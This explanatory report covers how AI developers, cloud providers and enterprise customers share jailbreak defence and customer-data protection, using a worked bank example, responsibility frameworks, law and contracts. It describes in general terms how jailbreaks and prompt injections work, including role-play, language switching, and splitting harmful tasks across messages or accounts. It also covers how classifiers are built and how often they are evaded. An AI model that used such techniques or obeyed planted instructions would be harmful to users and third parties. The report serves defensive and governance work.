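# Jailbreak Defence and Customer-Data Protection: How AI Developers and Enterprise Customers Divide Safety Work

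## What jailbreaks and data leaks are, and what each party can see

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train such models and sell access to them, so a bank or hospital can use one in its own work without training one. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the organisation that deploys it is the customer. A cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft often acts as an intermediary, running the model on its own machines.

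The developer tries to stop people from getting the model's help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The customer has to keep its clients' confidential information away from people who have no right to it. Developers look for misuse in prompts (whatever people send to the model) and in the model's answers. But a bank's prompts are full of client data, and the bank has a duty to let as few people as possible read them.

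### Telling a jailbreak from a leak

The terms for these failures overlap, so for any incident it helps to ask who is attacking, whose rules they are breaking and who is harmed.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person using the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the main user writes something that gets round the restrictions on the model's output. Techniques that sometimes work include role-play, translating the request into a less common language, and building up to it through messages that each look harmless. These restrictions are usually the developer's, and the people in danger are mostly outsiders. If a bank employee talks a model into writing malware, the victims are whoever the malware hits. The bank could also lose access to the model, as OpenAI's *Safety best practices* warns customers that one user's misuse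 can disrupt access for the whole organisation.

In prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, the user is innocent, and the attacker may never use the assistant directly. The attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document and waits for a model to read them while working for someone else. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, attributes the weakness to the underlying technology, which does not distinguish between instructions and data. It calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an attacker can steer into using its powers on the attacker's behalf. The attack targets rules set by the customer, who usually also bears the losses.

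Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* noted in 2024 that people often conflate the two terms. NIST's vocabulary does not fully separate them, because it includes "direct" prompt injection, in which the user overrides the application's instructions. The narrower sense of prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads, is more useful for dividing up safety work because it identifies the case where the user is a victim.

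A data leak is any outcome in which client data reaches someone who should not have it. An injected instruction can cause one, but so can an ordinary mistake. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that staff may inadvertently put sensitive information into prompts. A leak is harder to classify when a curious employee tricks the assistant into showing a file that the employee may not open. As in a jailbreak, the attacker is the main user, and the trick can be word for word the same, but the broken rule is the bank's and the injured party is the bank's client. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, and it separates "privacy compromise" from "misuse enablement", which covers getting round restrictions meant to prevent harm to others. That seems the right approach, because sorting incidents by technique would send the employee's case to the developer, where nobody could tell that anything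 had gone wrong.

### One request, step by step

An imaginary bank gives its lending staff an assistant that searches client files and drafts emails. The bank wrote the application and runs the search on its own servers. The model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which the bank reaches through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts other companies' models. Banks are a demanding case. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Scott DePasquale, who heads an industry group that many bank security chiefs belong to, as saying that a bank needs to settle "who holds the data, who holds the keys", what automated review can see, and when a human may look.

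A loan officer asks an AI assistant to summarise what the lender agreed with a client last year and draft a note to the client's finance director about the new repayment dates.

She has already signed in, so the bank knows who she is, which team she belongs to and which clients she handles, while AWS and Anthropic know nothing about her. Vendors supply tools for managing access (OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists single sign-on, custom roles and audit logs), but only the bank can set them up with the details of its staff and their clients.

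The application then adds her words to a system prompt, the standing instructions that describe the assistant's job. The bank writes these instructions and can change them in an afternoon. Some applications also attach a label for the user. OpenAI, for example, recommends but does not require a "safety identifier". It advises customers to hash the username first, which turns it into a code that stays the same for each person without showing the name. A developer could use this code to tell that one person sent forty strange requests, but not whether that person was a trainee or the head of compliance.

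The next step is document search, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds relevant passages in the bank's files and pastes them into the prompt. NIST gives the example of a financial assistant that receives a company's quarterly results along with the user's question. This step matters most for client data because it is the last point at which anyone can check a file against a person's permissions; afterwards, the passages are plain text. Microsoft (2024) promised business customers that its AI services would display their data only to users with the appropriate permissions, but the customer grants those permissions. If the bank's search tool runs under a single account that can open everything, it will return a confidential merger file to anyone who asks a question close enough to it, and the resulting prompt will look normal to every later system.

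The prompt now leaves the bank for AWS. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that its own Bedrock team owns, and developers have no access to those accounts, to the logs or to customers' prompts. Before anything runs, Bedrock checks a setting that the bank controls. AWS's *Data retention* describes a scale that starts at "none", under which AWS writes nothing to durable storage, and rises to "aws_review", under which AWS keeps prompts and answers and its staff may read them. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Fable, so a bank that has chosen "none" gets an error message where the answer should be. (AWS can grant exceptions, account by account, in coordination with the developer.)

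A safety classifier, which is a separate AI system, screens the request. An April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that classifiers read inputs and outputs and assign a type of harm and a level of confidence. Fable 5, the first model in the series, has classifiers that block certain content in cybersecurity and biology. When one of them blocks something, AWS returns an ordinary success code with a "refusal" marker and the category of the restriction. The bank's programmers have to check for that marker, since software that looks only at the status code would treat the refusal as a normal reply. The loan officer's note passes. The merger file would pass too, because a classifier that looks for malware and pathogens doesn't check whether an accurate summary is going to the wrong colleague.

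The model then writes its answer and keeps no memory of the exchange. Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, with no prompts or answers stored in them. The draft goes back to the application, and the loan officer reads it before she sends it. Her review is an important safeguard. NIST points out that when software acts on a model's output without human supervision, an attacker who can influence the output can cause privacy violations downstream. If the assistant sent its own emails, a planted instruction could change what an email said or who received it before anyone checked.

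The logs remain, and the bank and AWS each have their own. The bank's conversation history and its record of who did what now contain client data, so they need the same protection as any other client file. AWS keeps a copy of the prompt and answer for up to 30 days.

| Step | The bank | AWS | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Knows and sets her permissions | Sees nothing | Sees nothing |
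| Application | Writes the standing instructions | Sees nothing yet | Sees nothing |
| Document search | Holds the files; decides what the search may return | Sees nothing yet | Sees nothing |
| Cloud platform | Chooses the retention setting | Receives the whole prompt | Has no access |
| Safety classifier | Sees a refusal and its category | Runs it | Supplies it with the model; sees no content |
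| Model | Sees the answer; can switch models | Runs it | Trains it; sees no content |
| Logs | Keeps its own | Keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days; staff may review them | Holds no content |

### How long the text stays, and with whom

The last column of that table applies to one model on one cloud service in late 2026, and would have been wrong six months earlier. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 only under a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. AWS has since stopped sharing content with developers and now reviews it itself. Its documentation still leaves some doubt about how much its staff may read. *Data retention* allows for review of any request to these models, while the edition of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*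 for AWS's European cloud limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged.

Who can see a bank's data differs on other routes. A bank that calls Anthropic's own service sends its text to Anthropic, which handles whatever data the rules require it to keep. If a bank uses OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI cannot see the prompts, but authorised Microsoft employees may read flagged ones. The position on Google's cloud is less clear. Google Cloud told customers on an August 2026 page that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, but according to Anthropic's more recent documentation, the retained data is held in the cloud provider's environment. A bank's lawyers would still want the contract to specify where that data is held.

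Two retention terms recur in all these arrangements. Under the first, zero data retention, the developer does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. However, Anthropic may still keep what the law requires, and it may hold inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session. Safety classifiers also continue to screen all traffic, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, because a classifier can check a request as it passes through without anyone storing it.

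Without a special arrangement, how long a customer's data is kept depends on the developer and the model. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. A customer who wants zero retention needs OpenAI's approval and becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. This seems fair, since a developer that sees less has to rely more on the customer to monitor use. Anthropic does not ordinarily retain conversations on its API, but it requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, which it designates as Covered Models and which include Fable 5.2. In 2026, a dispute arose over whether a developer should be able to insist on this. Until 31 December 2026, AWS gives zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 to customers who qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's scheme for keeping the monitoring data in the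 customer's own cloud account.

### Why neither side can do the other's job

Two people at the bank might send the same request for a summary of a client's takeover plans. One is advising the client. The other trades shares, and the bank has a legal duty to keep the plans from him. The prompts and retrieved passages are identical, but giving the trader the summary would be a serious breach. Anthropic cannot tell the two requests apart, because the staff directory and permissions that distinguish them never leave the bank.

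Letting the developer read more customer data would not obviously help and could do damage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that regulated firms told the company that many of them work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or non-public information, and that they want any human reviewer to be one of their own staff, trained and cleared for the purpose. A developer's employee who opened a bank's flagged prompt to check for misuse might be someone the bank is required to keep from seeing it.

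A bank that rents Fable through Bedrock, in turn, cannot apply the defences that are built into a model during training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists several of these among the main defences against misuse: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, fine-tuning the model on examples of refusal, and rewarding it for responses that people prefer. The bank can test its own application, limit what users type and add its own filter, as OpenAI advises its customers to do. These measures protect only that application, so someone who wants help with a pathogen can still go to another customer's product or open an account.

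The bank also sees only its own traffic. NIST notes that some attacks work across many separate queries and that some carry over from one model to another, so a jailbreak that succeeded at an insurer may well succeed at the bank. Anthropic says the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over multiple sessions and accounts, so checking each request separately and then discarding it is not enough. It wrote this in defence of its 30-day rule and gave no figures for how often such cases occur. The mechanism is still believable, because the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that models trained to refuse a harmful request may comply once somebody breaks it into steps. Those steps need not all come from one login, and a customer who received only two of them would see two ordinary technical questions.

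On Bedrock, however, Anthropic can't look for patterns across customers either, because it sees none of the content. AWS holds the stored traffic and can look for patterns in it, but only among its own customers, and it cannot retrain Claude as Anthropic can. The April version of AWS's abuse-detection page allowed for sharing anonymised classifier statistics with developers, which might show that attempts in some category were rising but not how any of them worked. To learn how they worked, Anthropic has to rely on its own testing and on the customers who come to it directly.

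## Assigning each duty: frameworks, law and contracts

When client data leaks through an AI system, each company involved can plausibly blame another. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, describes how the developer blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model. CoSAI wants companies to agree on who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. Its framework is one of several that propose how to divide the work, but only law and contracts can enforce a division.

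### The cloud model and its first adaptations

The shared-responsibility model comes from cloud computing. When companies began moving their systems onto rented machines, there was real confusion about whether the provider or the customer was liable for a breach, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026). The industry responded by dividing responsibility between them. In AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. Amazon secures the buildings, hardware and network. The customer decides who may log in and how to configure the service, so the customer is at fault if an employee leaves a storage folder open to the public.

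The customer's share of the security work depends on how much of the system it rents. A company that rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS) has to secure everything it installs on them. One that rents a managed platform (PaaS) secures only the application it builds there. One that buys a finished product (SaaS) mainly controls its users and data. The imaginary bank's lending assistant is a PaaS case, because the bank wrote the application and AWS runs the model underneath.

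This scheme fits AI less well, for two reasons. The developer is often a third company, separate from both the customer and the cloud provider. And a model can misbehave even when every setting is correct, because its behaviour depends on its training and the text it receives. Manral (2023) made an early proposal in *Generative AI*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards. The proposal dealt with neither problem very well. It kept the IaaS, PaaS and SaaS categories and had only two parties, the provider of AI services and their user, so a bank running Anthropic's model on Amazon's cloud could not have used it to tell the two companies' duties apart.

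Microsoft instead divides an AI system into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use that application. It generally assigns security duties to whoever performs the task. In SaaS products such as Copilot, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the full application stack, including the safety systems, but leaves customers to secure the data they supply and manage how their staff use the service. In PaaS, it shares responsibility for model design, tuning and integration with the customer. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with SaaS because it leaves them with the least to do, which is reasonable advice and also favours Microsoft's own products.

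AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* classifies customers by how much of the system they own, from Scope 1, where an employee uses a public chatbot, to Scope 5, where the organisation trains its own model. The lending assistant falls in Scope 3, which covers applications built on somebody else's model. AWS's example for that scope is a support chatbot that uses Claude through Bedrock. The matrix helps a company work out which questions to ask, such as whose legal terms apply, but it does not assign each duty to an owner.

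### CoSAI's five layers and its one-owner rule

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) tries to do that. CoSAI approved the framework in May 2026. It has five layers, compared with three in Microsoft's.

- **AI business and usage** covers the decision to deploy a system and compliance with the rules of the industry. At the bank, this is work for senior management and the compliance department.
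- **AI information** covers data: its classification, what the system may retrieve, and "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval.
- **AI application** is the software built around the model, which in this case the bank wrote.
- **AI platform** is the service that runs the model, here Bedrock.
- **AI model provider** covers training, testing and the disclosure of known weaknesses, all of which fall to Anthropic.

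The framework then sets out four operating models. AI-SaaS is a finished product such as ChatGPT. AI-PaaS is a platform for building applications, and CoSAI lists Bedrock as an example. Agent-PaaS is a platform for building agents, which are systems that take actions as well as producing text. Under IaaS, the customer runs a model itself on rented machines and carries the most responsibility. The categories leave some room for argument. Chuvala's *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, a practitioner's attempt to apply the scheme to Claude, treats Bedrock as IaaS rather than AI-PaaS.

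CoSAI's central rule is "exactly one accountable party per activity". It takes the term "accountable" from RACI, a management method in which the *responsible* party does the work and the *accountable* party answers for whether it was done properly. The two may be different organisations. For content filtering, CoSAI makes the model provider accountable and the deploying organisation responsible.

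CoSAI's example is a prompt injection that gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for keeping one customer's processes separate from another's, which limits the damage. The application developer should have validated inputs and prevented the chatbot from reaching the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data and decided what the chatbot could access. An investigator could check each party's duties separately instead of facing one unanswerable question about fault.

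However, the framework breaks its own rule. Its main responsibility table marks several layers as "Shared" for the customer and "Provider-managed" for the provider. In the IaaS column, it labels the data layer both "Customer-owned", which by CoSAI's definition means the provider offers no default controls, and "Provider-managed", which means the provider owns and operates it. A later table of evidence lists two accountable parties for the information, application and platform layers. A company that copied these tables into its contracts would also copy the ambiguity that CoSAI set out to remove.

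Chuvala sensibly proposes dividing each activity until every part has one owner. If one company hosts an application and another hosts the model, "uptime" has two owners, but "uptime of the application" and "availability of the model" have one each. The same method works for the documents a search tool adds to a prompt. CoSAI says that the customer and the provider share responsibility for these on a PaaS platform. At the bank, where the search runs on the bank's own servers, the bank alone should be responsible for choosing the documents, and AWS should be responsible for protecting them once it receives them.

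Agents make duties harder to assign because responsibility shifts as they gain independence. CoSAI grades autonomy from L0, where the system only supplies information, to L5, where it makes decisions across different areas and people review them afterwards. At L0 and L1, the user or deploying organisation is accountable. At L2 and L3, accountability moves to the application developer, and at L4 and L5 the company supplying the agent platform shares it. The loan officer's assistant is at about L2, since she approves each draft. At that level, CoSAI requires a quarterly test of the human override mechanism. At L4 and L5, it also requires tests of the off switch, monthly or after each deployment. The shift from user to developer matters less at the bank because the bank is both. AWS (2026) and Microsoft have each added a separate scheme for agents to their general ones.

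### Where the frameworks disagree

The frameworks differ most on who should filter out jailbreaks. Microsoft places filtering in the platform layer and builds it into its hosted services. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for filtering and for the model's built-in safety instructions, whichever operating model the customer uses. Manral gave the customer "a lot of the prompt filtering" even in SaaS, where the customer usually cannot alter what happens between the prompt and the model. Microsoft and CoSAI's approach makes more sense, because a company that buys a finished assistant can tell its staff not to attack it but cannot retrain the filter.

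Prompt injection divides them too: AWS's *Prompt injection security* makes prevention the customer's job, while CoSAI gives part of it to the model provider.

The Cloud Security Alliance now has a much larger scheme than Manral's. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 controls in 18 domains, with guidance for five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider (the Alliance's term for a supplier of the platform that connects and governs models), AI customer and cloud service provider. An organisation can hold several roles at once. The bank is an AI customer and also an application provider, because it built the assistant. If it read only the guidance for customers, it would miss much of its work.

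The Alliance also accepts shared ownership, which CoSAI rejects. One of the Alliance's controls is to set out the "shared ownership and applicability" of every control in the matrix. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) calls for named owners inside the customer's organisation, such as one for supplier risk and another for regulatory compliance. It is therefore closer to a checklist, while CoSAI's framework is closer to a procedure for settling disputes. A bank could sensibly use the Alliance's controls to identify the duties and CoSAI's rule to assign them.

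### What data protection law assigns

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns its own roles, and companies cannot opt out of them. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The bank is the controller for its lending files, and AWS is its processor. Much of the information in those files is about companies, which the GDPR does not protect, but the finance director's name, email address and remarks about the loan are personal data.

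Article 28 requires a written contract between the controller and the processor. The processor must act only on the controller's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality and keep the data secure. It needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor. It must delete or return the data when the service ends, and give the controller the information needed for an audit. The controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, so a bank that never examined AWS's security would be breaking the rules even if no data leaked.

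Each company's role depends on what it does with the data, whatever the contract calls it. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use. A developer that stores a bank's prompts to produce the bank's answers is acting for the bank. If it stores them to find attackers among all its customers, it is acting at least partly for its own purposes and may owe a controller's duties to the people whose data is in those prompts.

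Anthropic's position on Bedrock is less obvious. It receives none of the bank's content, but that is not a complete defence, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2018, in a case about Facebook pages, that a company can be a joint controller without having access to the data. Anthropic made human review a condition of using Fable, so a lawyer could argue that it helped to decide why AWS keeps the prompts. That would be an aggressive reading, since setting a condition of sale falls short of running a joint operation.

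Anyone harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from the controller. A processor is liable only if it broke a rule addressed to processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. Where more than one company is responsible for the same damage, the victim may recover the whole sum from any of them without working out which was more at fault. The company that paid can then claim the others' shares from them.

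In the United States, a federal law known as HIPAA creates a comparable arrangement for health data. A hospital that wants an outside company to handle identifiable patient records must first sign a business associate agreement with it. The agreement states what the company may do with the records and requires it to protect them, to report any use the agreement does not allow and to hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the agreement ends, the company must return or destroy the records if that is feasible. The company is also directly liable to the regulator for some failures. US guidance treats a cloud provider as a business associate even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key, so a developer is not exempt just because it cannot read the records. Chuvala notes that Anthropic's HIPAA-ready offerings apply to supported plans, so a hospital has to check that its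 agreement covers the product it is using.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act places duties on the developer for risks that data protection law barely covers, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had duties that include giving technical documentation to companies that build on their models. More duties apply where a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The provider of such a model must test it adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

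The largest developers therefore have a legal duty to defend against jailbreaks that create systemic risk. The bank's most likely accident, one client's loan terms reaching the wrong employee, would fall far short of that threshold, so the Act leaves it to the GDPR, banking secrecy rules and the bank's contracts.

Under the Act, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work is a deployer. Most of a deployer's duties arise only when the system is "high-risk", a legal category that includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. A deployer of such a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. These rules were due to apply to uses such as credit scoring in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.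 It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The lending assistant is probably not high-risk, because it summarises correspondence with companies and does not score people. That could change if the bank added even a modest feature, such as rating individual applicants. The bank would then be the system's provider as well as its deployer, because it built the system and put it into service under its own name, and providers have much heavier duties. Either way, the Act covers little of ordinary security. By Bregkou's count, it fully covers only 50 of the Alliance's 247 controls, partly covers 112 and does not cover the other 85. Bregkou attributes this to the Act's focus on AI-specific obligations such as transparency and human oversight, which leaves infrastructure security to other standards.

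### What the contracts promise

CoSAI states plainly that its framework sets no penalties and assigns no liability, and it tells companies to settle those matters by contract. The Alliance's guidelines list what a service agreement should contain, including:

- security requirements, with the division of responsibility written in
- logging, and a process for managing changes
- how the parties will handle and communicate incidents
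- rights to audit and to third-party assessment
- data privacy, termination and the means of moving to another supplier.

A company that uses a model through a cloud platform may have two sets of terms to read. AWS advises Scope 3 customers to check both the service provider's terms and the model provider's terms for using the model within that service. For customers that deal directly with a developer, the standard terms that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 are a useful guide, and they are very similar.

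Each company acts as the customer's data processor and agrees not to train its models on business customers' content by default. Each also promises to maintain security measures for the data it handles. Neither promises that its model will resist jailbreaks or injected instructions, and both disclaim all warranties except those they expressly give.

The customer must follow the developer's usage policy and is responsible for **misuse** by its users. The developer can suspend a customer that breaks the policy, which gives the customer a strong reason to monitor its own staff, particularly when the developer cannot see who they are.

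An **indemnity** is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Within limits, both developers will defend a customer against claims that its use of the service infringes intellectual property. The customer defends the developer against claims arising from the customer's inputs or from use that breaks the terms. Neither standard indemnity covers a client whose confidential file the model disclosed to the wrong person.

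Both sets of terms cap **liability** for most claims at roughly what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the bank paid a developer $2 million in that period and a leak cost it $30 million in compensation and repairs, it could recover about $2 million under these terms, even if it could prove that a weakness in the model was to blame. A major bank might well negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, but a small firm that accepts the terms online will not.

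On Bedrock, the bank's main contract is with Amazon. Chuvala points out that this changes whom the bank can turn to, because obligations on incident response and data location come through the cloud provider. Amazon's terms also leave the customer legally responsible for AI-generated output, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents. It reports that a September 2026 revision removed an explicit reference to the data processing addendum governing data transfers to Anthropic but kept the requirement for the customer's consent.

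That kind of edit is easy to miss, and a product page does not replace the contract. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* promises that inputs and outputs are "never shared with model providers". That was not true of Fable 5 in June 2026, though it matches AWS's current documentation again. A bank's lawyers would be wise to keep a dated copy of the terms and ask for notice before the terms change.

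Chuvala warns that a model's behaviour can change between minor versions, and recommends a clause requiring the developer to announce any change that could affect the customer's own tests. He also notes that the contract with Anthropic does not specify how much an agent may do without approval, so the customer has to decide that and write it down.

### Dividing the bank's duties

The table applies the one-owner rule to the lending assistant, which runs Fable 5.2 on Bedrock. Where the bank owns a duty, the table also names a department, so that people know whom to contact during an incident.

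| Duty | Owner | Evidence that it was done |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test the model and its classifiers to withstand jailbreaks and planted instructions | Anthropic | Model card and red-team results for the exact version in use |
| Announce changes in behaviour and newly found weaknesses | Anthropic | Dated notices, checked against the bank's record of model versions |
| Run the safety classifiers on every request | AWS | An agreed test case that returns the refusal marker |
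| Look for misuse in stored traffic | AWS | Written review procedure and a log of staff access to content |
| Secure the machines that run the model, and keep customers' traffic separate | AWS | Independent audit report and summary of penetration tests |
| Choose the retention setting and limit who can change it | Bank: cloud security | Configuration history, with an alert for each change |
| Keep search results within each employee's permissions | Bank: data governance | Results of the same query from accounts with different rights |
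| Decide what the assistant may do without approval | Bank: application team | Version history of its instructions and tool permissions |
| Check each draft before it leaves the bank | Bank: lending department | Approval record for every message sent |
| Establish that this use of personal data is lawful | Bank: compliance | Signed processing agreement and impact assessment |
| Lead the response to a leak through the assistant | Bank: incident manager | Report of a practice exercise that included AWS |

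Some of these rows split a task between two parties. AWS is responsible if a safety classifier was switched off, and Anthropic is responsible if the classifier ran but missed an obvious attack. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* divides emergencies in a similar way, with Amazon responding to incidents in Bedrock itself and the customer handling those on its own side. The bank's incident manager would still have to coordinate with AWS in the first hours, when nobody yet knows which side the incident is on.

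The evidence varies a lot in strength. The bank can run its own search tests in an afternoon and repeat them at any time. It can ask for a SOC 2 Type II report on AWS's infrastructure, in which an outside auditor examines how security controls worked over a period of months. That report will not show whether Claude resists jailbreaks, so for that the bank depends mainly on results that Anthropic chose to publish. CoSAI lists model cards and red-team results among the minimum evidence to demand from a developer, but it sets no pass mark, so a candid report of a weak defence would meet the requirement.

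The duty to tell Anthropic what AWS learns about new attacks from the stored traffic is missing because nobody could own it under the present arrangements. The bank is not a party to any agreement between the two companies, so it can only ask AWS in writing what it reports to developers and how quickly.

### Who should answer for faults the customer cannot fix

Vendors wrote much of this material. CoSAI's named contributors are Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, and Microsoft and AWS published schemes for their own products. A customer might reasonably suspect that "shared responsibility" is a way for vendors to disclaim faults that only they can fix.

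AWS compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form, and concludes that the customer must prevent both. But a careful programmer can keep commands and data apart in a database, and current models give the customer no equally dependable way to do this. The customer can reduce the harm an injected instruction does but cannot remove the model's tendency to follow it. Microsoft likewise holds that the customer configures an agent's controls and is then responsible for the outcome. SoftwareOne (2026), a reseller of business software, calls that position reasonable but warns customers not to treat it as settled.

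The best reply is that whoever can change the thing that failed should be responsible for it. On this test, Anthropic is responsible for the model's susceptibility, however Amazon words its documentation, and the bank is responsible for the decision to connect the model to every client file. CoSAI's injection example divides responsibility almost exactly this way, which counts against the suspicion that its framework exists only to protect its contributors. The GDPR applies a related test, which is who actually decides how to use the data.

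Microsoft's formula sounds the same but is weaker. It assigns each duty to whoever *performs* the task, so a vendor can shed a duty by declining to perform it. If a platform shipped without a jailbreak filter, a customer who added one would become responsible for filtering, even though the vendor was in a far better position to do it. A fair rule also has to take into account who could do the work well.

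A customer may also have control on paper that it can't use in practice. When AWS introduced the setting that sent prompts to Anthropic, Securosis, a security research firm, accepted that configuring it was the customer's job but objected that AWS had given no warning. It also objected that anyone with the right kind of key could change the setting for a whole account before the security team had heard of it. The bank had formal control of its data but no realistic chance to exercise it. A customer held responsible for a setting should at least get notice of it, a safe default and a way to restrict who can change it.

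The principle also leaves the customer responsible to its own clients. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The sum was only C$812.02, and the case concerned bad advice rather than a leak. Still, a bank that blamed the model when answering a client could expect its argument to be rejected too, because the bank chose the model and the client did not.

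So the bank pays first and should then be able to pursue whichever party had control over the fault. Standard contracts weaken this remedy because they cap liability at one year's fees, so the developer bears little of the cost of a fault that only it could have fixed. Removing the cap entirely would be hard to justify while nobody knows how to build a model that resists every attack, and few developers could insure against that risk. It seems fairer for a customer with enough bargaining power to ask for a higher cap on losses caused by a weakness that the developer knew about and failed to disclose. CoSAI already makes disclosure the developer's duty, and the developer's own test records could show whether it knew.

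## How developers build and test defences against jailbreaks

Developers combine several defences against jailbreaks because they expect each one to fail sometimes. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers on the conversation as it happens. They may also send blocked requests to a weaker model, limit the riskiest capabilities to vetted users, and restrict or ban accounts used for repeated attempts. Making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so developers aim to make successful attacks difficult and limit what attackers gain from them.

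### Teaching the model to refuse

Before release, developers train a model to refuse by showing it good refusals and rewarding the responses they want. They now also train it against attacks. OpenAI has other AI models write jailbreaks against its own models, and it uses some of these attackers to produce training material.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. On the most severe biology prompts, Astra refused 98.2% and Sol refused 10.3%. The comparison favours Astra because attacker models wrote these prompts specifically to beat older models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Even if all of Astra's cybersecurity failures were in that half, it still refused 83% of the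 cybersecurity prompts there.

A real attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would get through about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one trick will probably refuse a close variation. OpenAI therefore runs a second test in which attackers adapt over several messages, and the model passes only if it resists every one of a set number of attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test.

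Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes current methods as changing surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities, so a prompt worded in a way the training did not anticipate can still elicit them. Developers can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but vaccine researchers need the same knowledge of pathogens, and a model can sometimes piece together what the filter removed.

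An experiment from early 2025 suggests that refusal training alone did little to stop jailbreaks at the time. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) replayed a sample of attackers' prompts against several versions of an Anthropic model. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the version with refusal training to about 14%. A classifier on the input cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second on the output cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low probably because attackers had reworded their questions to get past the classifiers and lost some of the harmful meaning. Astra's scores suggest that refusal training has improved a lot since then, but both companies still add classifiers to it.

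### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, begin with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English. It names forbidden material, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and related material that is permitted, such as high-school chemistry. Without the rules on permitted material, the classifier would block far too much.

The team gives these rules to a model that has not been trained to refuse requests. That model writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any accidental refusals. The team then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, while an automated attacker generates new techniques. Finally, the team adds many harmless queries and fine-tunes a language model on the whole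 collection to tell harmful text from harmless text. When a new danger appears, the team can edit the rules and run the process again.

One of the resulting classifiers reads the prompt. Another reads the answer while the model is still writing it, and so has to judge a text from its beginning. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates

p(harmful | text so far),

the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Early in training, the classifier's estimate at each token counts on its own. Later, the training gradually shifts to the highest estimate so far, because in real use a single high score stops the answer for good.

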